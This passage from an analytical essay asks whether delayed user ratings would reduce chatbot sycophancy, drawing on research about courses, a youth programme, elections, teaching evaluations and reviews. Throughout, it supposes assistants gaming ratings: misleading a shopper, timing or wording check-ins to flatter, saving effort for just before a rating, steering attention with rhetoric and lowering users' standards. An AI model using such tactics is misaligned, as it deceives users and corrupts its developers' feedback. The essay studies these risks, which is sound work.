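Part of the finding holds despite this objection. The grading model's instructions required the belief to be false, so the data still show that people can be satisfied with an assistant that has misled them, sometimes after the false belief has harmed them. However, the researchers checked this classification on only a handful of examples, and it depends on the model correctly judging what is true from a transcript.

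The study also reports low ratings for harmful value judgements, but that figure deserves little weight. It found no clear examples to check the classifier against, and detected no cases in the 1.5 million ordinary conversations.

A fairer test would identify bad outcomes without using the user's opinion of them. Researchers could select conversations in which the user reports a concrete setback after following advice, such as a blocked number or a lost deposit. The share of these users who rated the assistant badly would be a rough measure of how often outcomes correct ratings in real life. This test would still miss users who never came back to report what happened, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't follow users from one conversation to the next.

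One proposal is for assistants to check in with users periodically, much as people do in their relationships. This would produce more evidence about outcomes, but the assistant would be asking about its own advice. It could learn to word the question favourably, or to ask when the user is in a good mood. A form that the company sends separately, with fixed wording and the original answer attached, would leave less room for this.

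### What OpenAI has said about longer-term feedback

After OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025, it acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. It said it was revising its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

That promise doesn't specify what OpenAI would measure. The company could ask people to rate an old answer again, which would produce a delayed rating. It could instead average each person's immediate ratings over several months, which would show whether they tire of the assistant but not whether its advice worked. Or it could count how often people come back.

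*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* describes OpenAI's existing tests in more detail. Before a release, OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two answers, and their patterns of use. The ratings and choices are immediate judgements. Patterns of use can reflect later experience, but only if the test runs long enough to capture it.

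These tests had favoured the update. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, some testers had felt that the model was slightly "off", but users' positive reactions persuaded OpenAI to launch it. OpenAI also said, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal. A delayed rating would be added to the same mixture of signals, so its effect would depend partly on which others it displaced.

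Patterns of use are a poor substitute for delayed ratings because people can come to want an AI more while liking it less, as some did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Choosing between versions by how much people use them also creates an outer loop of the kind Krueger and colleagues studied.

The shop example shows how such a measure could go wrong even if no one becomes attached to the assistant. A shopper who hears the truth buys nothing and has little reason to return, while one who hears the false claim buys a television, comes back on day 12 for help with the picture, and returns again for speakers. Unless she finds out the claim was false and leaves, the shop's usage figures will be higher for the assistant that misled her.

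## Delayed judgements of courses, politicians, programmes and products

Researchers collected late judgements of university courses, politicians and charity programmes long before chatbots had user ratings. Some of these studies cover years or decades, much longer than any trial with an AI, and a few compare what people said with what had happened to them.

### A course that seemed to work

Michael Conway and Michael Ross (1984) ran an experiment with students who wanted to improve their study skills. The students rated their own skills, and the researchers then randomly assigned some to a short study-skills course and the rest to a waiting list. Afterwards, they asked everyone to recall their original ratings. Students who had taken the course remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had reported, while those on the waiting list made no consistent error. The course-takers also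 reported more improvement and expected better grades, but the course didn't raise their grades.

A likely explanation is that people expect a course to improve them. If their skills seem about the same afterwards, they can still see an improvement by remembering their old skills as worse than they were.

This matters for how a company words a delayed rating. "How much did the assistant help you?" asks the user to compare her situation now with her situation before. Her rating rises if her situation improves, but also if she comes to remember the past as worse than it was. A tutoring assistant that occasionally remarked on how lost she had been at the start would raise her rating without teaching her anything. The television shopper is less exposed to this because she isn't comparing herself with an earlier self.

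A company can avoid part of the problem by recording users' own descriptions of their situation at the start and calculating the change itself. Conway and Ross could detect the error only because they had the original ratings. But stored ratings don't correct an inflated view of the present, and the course-takers were also too optimistic about their grades. An independent measure, such as an exam result, is safer than either self-report where one exists.

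The delay in this experiment was short, and the students gave their recollections before they received their grades, the clearest evidence of the course's outcome. Nobody was adjusting the course to make those recollections more flattering, and the bias arose without any persuasion beyond whatever led the students to expect a benefit.

### Men who said the programme had helped

Participants in a Massachusetts youth programme had much more time to judge it. Richard Clark Cabot started the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study in 1935 to prevent delinquency. The organisers matched boys in pairs by age and background and randomly chose one of each pair to receive about five years of help from a counsellor. More than half of the treated boys got tutoring, over 100 got medical or psychiatric attention, and almost half went to summer camps. The other boys received no organised help. By the end, each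 group had 253 boys.

In *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects*, McCord (1978) traced the men through court records, hospital records and personal contact thirty years after the programme finished. According to NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995), about two thirds of the treated men she located felt that the programme had improved their lives, and most remembered their counsellors fondly. Yet the treated group had done worse than the controls on crime, death, disease, occupational status and job satisfaction.

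A later paper on the same men, *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program*, combined several of these measures. It counted a man's outcome as undesirable if he had been convicted of a serious crime, had died before 35, or had been diagnosed with alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression. This was true of 42% of the treated men and 32% of the controls. If the programme had made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

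The evidence of harm is inconclusive. According to Northeastern University, follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 had found no difference in criminal behaviour between the groups. But none of the three follow-ups found the benefit that most of the men reported.

These men had seen more of the consequences than any chatbot user has when a rating form arrives, but they could not see how their lives would have gone without the programme. A man with a steady job and good memories of his counsellor had good reason to think it had worked. A man with a criminal record could reasonably suppose that he would have done even worse without help.

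Given these percentages, any one man could have learned little about the programme from his own life. If it caused some bad outcomes and prevented none, then of every 42 treated men with a bad outcome, about 32 would have had one anyway and the programme caused the other 10. A man who blamed the programme for his bad outcome would have been wrong about three times in four. The harm also kept some of the men best placed to complain from doing so, because those who had died before 35 couldn't answer a questionnaire.

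This *missing counterfactual* limits what raters can learn from hindsight, however long the rating window is. A shopper who asked for 8K and got 4K can judge her purchase from the outcome because she knows she would otherwise have kept her money. The outcome isn't enough when she would also need to know how a different career would have gone, what would have happened if she had stayed in her marriage, or whether she would have slept better that month anyway.

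### Letting another group supply the comparison

McCord could see what the individual men couldn't, because she had a control group. A company could similarly assign users at random to different versions of an assistant and later ask them all the same question about their own situation, such as how well they are sleeping, rather than how much the assistant helped. Users wouldn't need to know how they would have fared with another version.

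Reinforcement learning can make this comparison as part of ordinary training. If the reward is how users are doing a month later, training makes the model more likely to give answers that leave people better off on average, even though no single user can tell what difference an answer made.

One drawback is noise. A study needs about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between the treated men and the controls. It would need about 1,400 if the difference were half as large, and most advice from a chatbot surely matters less than five years of counselling. The other drawback is that an assistant in contact with users can change how they describe their situation. A counsellor would have found it much harder to influence McCord's court and hospital records. An assistant's developers will rarely have records like these, although a returned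 television or an exam mark comes close.

Nobody in the youth study had a reason to game the late judgement, because the counsellors were not working towards what the boys would say in middle age.

### Voters and the last few rounds

Politicians do have such a reason. An election is a delayed rating in which the politician being judged can talk to the raters right up to the vote. Studies of real elections suggest that voters judge past performance poorly, but many things happen at once in a country, so the results could have other explanations.

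Huber, Hill and Lenz (2012) therefore built simplified games for *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making*. An "allocator" paid participants an amount in each of many rounds, and participants then decided whether to keep that allocator or replace it with another. The sensible approach was to count every round equally. The researchers told participants this and gave them a financial reason to do it, but the biases still appeared.

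One experiment varied how much notice people had that they would need to make a choice. People with short notice gave more weight to recent rounds than people with longer notice. Those with longer notice could presumably judge as they went, while the others had to judge from memory. A company could apply this by telling the shopper at the end of the chat that it will ask her on day 30 how the advice turned out.

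An example with invented numbers shows how much a bias towards recent events could matter. Suppose a user has ten conversations with an assistant before rating it. An honest assistant is worth 6 out of 10 to her every time. Another is worth 5 in the first eight conversations and 9 in the last two, because it puts its effort into pleasing her just before she rates it. If all ten conversations count equally, the honest assistant averages 6 and the other 5.8. If the last two count double, the other averages 6.3. It averages more than the honest assistant whenever each of the last two conversations counts more than 1.33 times as much as an earlier one.

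In another of the experiments, a lottery unrelated to the allocator affected people's earnings, and its result influenced whether they kept the allocator. For AI ratings, this kind of luck averages out like other chance errors, unless the assistant can influence when the rating form appears and learns to show it to people who have just had good news.

Rhetoric did more direct damage, since Huber and colleagues found that it could lead people to weigh recent performance more heavily than overall performance. It could do this without misstating any fact about the allocator, by changing which facts people considered. An assistant could do the same on day 29 by asking whether this week's help with the sound settings had been useful. The false claim about 8K would still be in the chat log, and the shopper might even remember it, but she would be thinking about the sound settings.

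The researchers controlled the payments and the rhetoric, so no allocator was learning how to win. The games show which weaknesses late judgements have when the outcome is fully visible and people have little time to forget, but not how far something trained on those judgements would exploit the weaknesses.

Outside the laboratory, voters must also work out who caused what. Caplan, Crampton and colleagues (2013), in *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Political Influence*, surveyed the public and political experts about how much politicians and institutions affect different outcomes. The public's answers showed large and frequent biases, and generally overestimated influence. If users overestimate an assistant's influence in the same way, it will get credit and blame for events it barely affected. Credit may be more common than blame, since people often ask for advice when things are at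 their worst, and many problems then ease without help.

Lag causes a different problem. Seixas and colleagues analyse policies whose costs come first and whose benefits arrive much later. Judging politicians by present conditions can normally counteract voters' mistaken beliefs about policy, but for policies like these it makes the effect of those beliefs worse. Advice can also make things worse before it makes them better. Someone who takes an assistant's suggestion to learn touch-typing will type more slowly for some weeks, and may be at her slowest when the rating form arrives. Her rating on day 30 would draw on real evidence of the outcome and still be less accurate than her rating on day 0, when she had only the assistant's word that it would help. An assistant trained on such ratings would learn to recommend whatever brings benefits before the rating is collected.

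### Students and their teachers

The best evidence that waiting changes little comes from student ratings of teaching. J. U. Overall and Herbert Marsh (1980) had students rate their courses at the end of term and again several years later, at least a year after graduating. By then, many had taken more advanced courses or started jobs, so they should have been better able to judge the teaching. Across 100 classes, the average early and late ratings correlated at 0.83, and the typical score hardly changed.

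The stability of these ratings could mean that students already recognised good teaching at the end of term, as supporters of immediate ratings might argue. It could also mean that they remembered their original verdict and repeated it years later, or that they learned nothing in later life about how they would have done with another teacher. Telling these explanations apart would require a measure of how much each teacher taught.

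*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) uses records of 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in its core courses. Everyone in introductory calculus follows the same syllabus and sits the same exam. The professors mark the papers jointly, each taking one question for all students, so lenient marking can't raise one professor's class above the others. All students must also take later courses that build on calculus, so Carrell and West could measure each professor's effect on results both in calculus and in the later courses.

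Professors affected students' results by about the same amount in calculus and in later courses. A professor who was one standard deviation better raised a student's result by about 5% of a standard deviation, or about 0.6 percentage points in calculus. But the professors whose students did well in calculus were generally not the ones whose students did well later. Students of more senior and experienced professors tended to do worse in calculus and better afterwards.

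Professors with higher student ratings tended to have students who did better in calculus but worse in later courses. Carrell and West ranked professors by how effectively students said each professor had helped them learn. This ranking had a correlation of 0.36 with the ranking by calculus results and −0.31 with the ranking by results in later courses. The same pattern held for all six rating questions they report. One professor ranked last for later results but sixth for student ratings and seventh for calculus results.

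The negative link is less certain than these figures suggest. In the statistical model, the correlation between a professor's two effects is only about −0.15, which is not distinguishable from zero. In a 2008 working paper, which also covered other subjects, Carrell and West concluded only that ratings were "poor predictors" of later achievement. The safer conclusion is that students' ratings didn't reward teaching with lasting benefits. The reason is also unclear. The professors saw the exam in advance, so some may have taught to it while others taught the subject more broadly. Students who did badly in calculus may also have worked harder afterwards.

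These are immediate ratings compared with a later outcome, since nobody asked the students to rate their calculus professors again. The obvious next step would be to ask them after a course in aeronautics or mechanics. If the argument for waiting is right, the correlation with later results should rise from −0.31 towards a positive number. If ratings are as stable as Overall and Marsh found, it can't rise very far. If the −0.31 correlation and that stability both held at the same university, the correlation between late ratings and later results could be at most about 0.27, and it could still be negative.

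The missing counterfactual is a reason to expect ratings to change little. A student who struggles in aeronautics may blame the aeronautics professor, the subject or herself. To blame her calculus professor, she would have to know that students from other calculus sections were finding aeronautics easier. She could learn this by talking to friends, but a chatbot user can hardly make the same comparison because chatbot conversations are private.

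Teachers have a motive to raise their ratings, because many American universities use them in promotion decisions. Carrell and West mention that professors elsewhere can inflate grades or cut difficult material to raise their ratings. Their data don't show whether anyone at the Academy was teaching for the ratings, and a professor who enjoyed preparing students for the exam would produce the same pattern.

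### Hotels, films and what happens before the review

Product reviews come closer to isolating the effect of time. A hotel guest has nearly all the evidence about her stay by checkout, so a review she writes three weeks later rests on the same experience as one she writes that evening. *The Impact of Temporal Distance on Online Ratings* (2026) studies this delay using 753,806 hotel reviews and a randomised experiment, and calls the distortion that comes with it "memory bias". The experiment is useful because guests ordinarily choose when to write, and those who write late may differ from those who write immediately.

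As with second ratings of a chatbot, a general drift in late reviews would matter for training only if its size differed between good and bad service.

Things that happen on the day of writing can also influence a review, even when they are unrelated to the service being reviewed. According to Rossi and Schleef's *Quality Disclosures and Disappointment*, Brandes and Dover (2022) found that people write 6.5% more hotel reviews on rainy days and that these reviews are 0.1 points lower on average.

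Rossi and Schleef studied what happens to a film's ratings when news about its quality arrives. They took 497,266 ratings from MovieLens, where people score films from half a star to five stars, and looked at the 40 days before and after each year's Academy Award nominations. After a nomination, the ratings of nominated films fell by 0.018 stars relative to films without one. The fall was somewhat larger, between about 0.03 and 0.05 stars, when they compared viewers with similar tastes before and after. A drop of 0.018 stars is small, equivalent to one viewer in 55 taking off a full star. Still, official praise lowered the scores, apparently by raising expectations that the films then failed to meet.

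Many people rate a film days or weeks after watching it, so some of them must have heard about the nomination in between. Rossi and Schleef suggest that watching the film may fix a viewer's opinion, so that later news doesn't change it, or that the news may make her reconsider the film by the standard of an award contender. They can't tell which happens, because the site records when people rate a film but not when they watch it.

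When Rossi and Schleef left out the first 15 days after the nominations, the fall grew from 0.018 to 0.033 stars, which slightly supports the idea that opinions are fixed. People who rate in those first days are the most likely to have watched the film beforehand, and their ratings seem to have changed least. The difference could have other causes, such as a change in who was rating, and the researchers treat such patterns only as indirect evidence.

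On either account, late praise didn't raise the average score. An assistant that kept praising the shopper's television might therefore gain nothing, and might even get a lower rating if she hadn't switched it on yet. In the trial by Morabito and colleagues, however, participants who had read an inflated description of a model still rated it higher after using it. The difference may be that film viewers know whether they enjoyed themselves, while someone who has written a letter to an employer doesn't know how it will be received. Lowering the shopper's standard would probably raise her rating more than praising the television.

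### Who had a reason to raise the score

The cases differ in what the interval contained, and also in whether anyone stood to gain from the result.

| Judgement | Time before it | Outcome evidence by then | Contact or outside influence meanwhile | Anyone trying to raise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study-skills course | Weeks | Students' own sense of progress, no grades yet | The course | No |
| Youth programme | About 30 years | A large part of a life, with nothing to compare it with | None from the programme | No |
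| Allocator games | One experiment | Every payment | Rhetoric chosen by the researchers | No |
| Real elections | Years | Conditions in the country, with unclear causes | Campaigning until the vote | Yes |
| Teaching, re-rated after graduation | Years | Later courses and jobs | Probably little | Possibly |
| Hotel reviews | Days or weeks | Nearly complete at checkout | Perhaps a request for a review | Hotels have a motive |
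| Film ratings | Unknown | Complete when the film ends | News of an award nomination | Not through the ratings studied |

The cleanest comparisons come from settings where nobody was trying to influence the late judgement, while the causes are hardest to separate in settings such as elections, where somebody was. A politician also learns from only a few elections, and a professor from one set of forms each term, whereas training can adjust an assistant to thousands of ratings at a time. A weakness that a politician might never discover, such as the extra weight people give to the last few rounds, could show up clearly in that much data.
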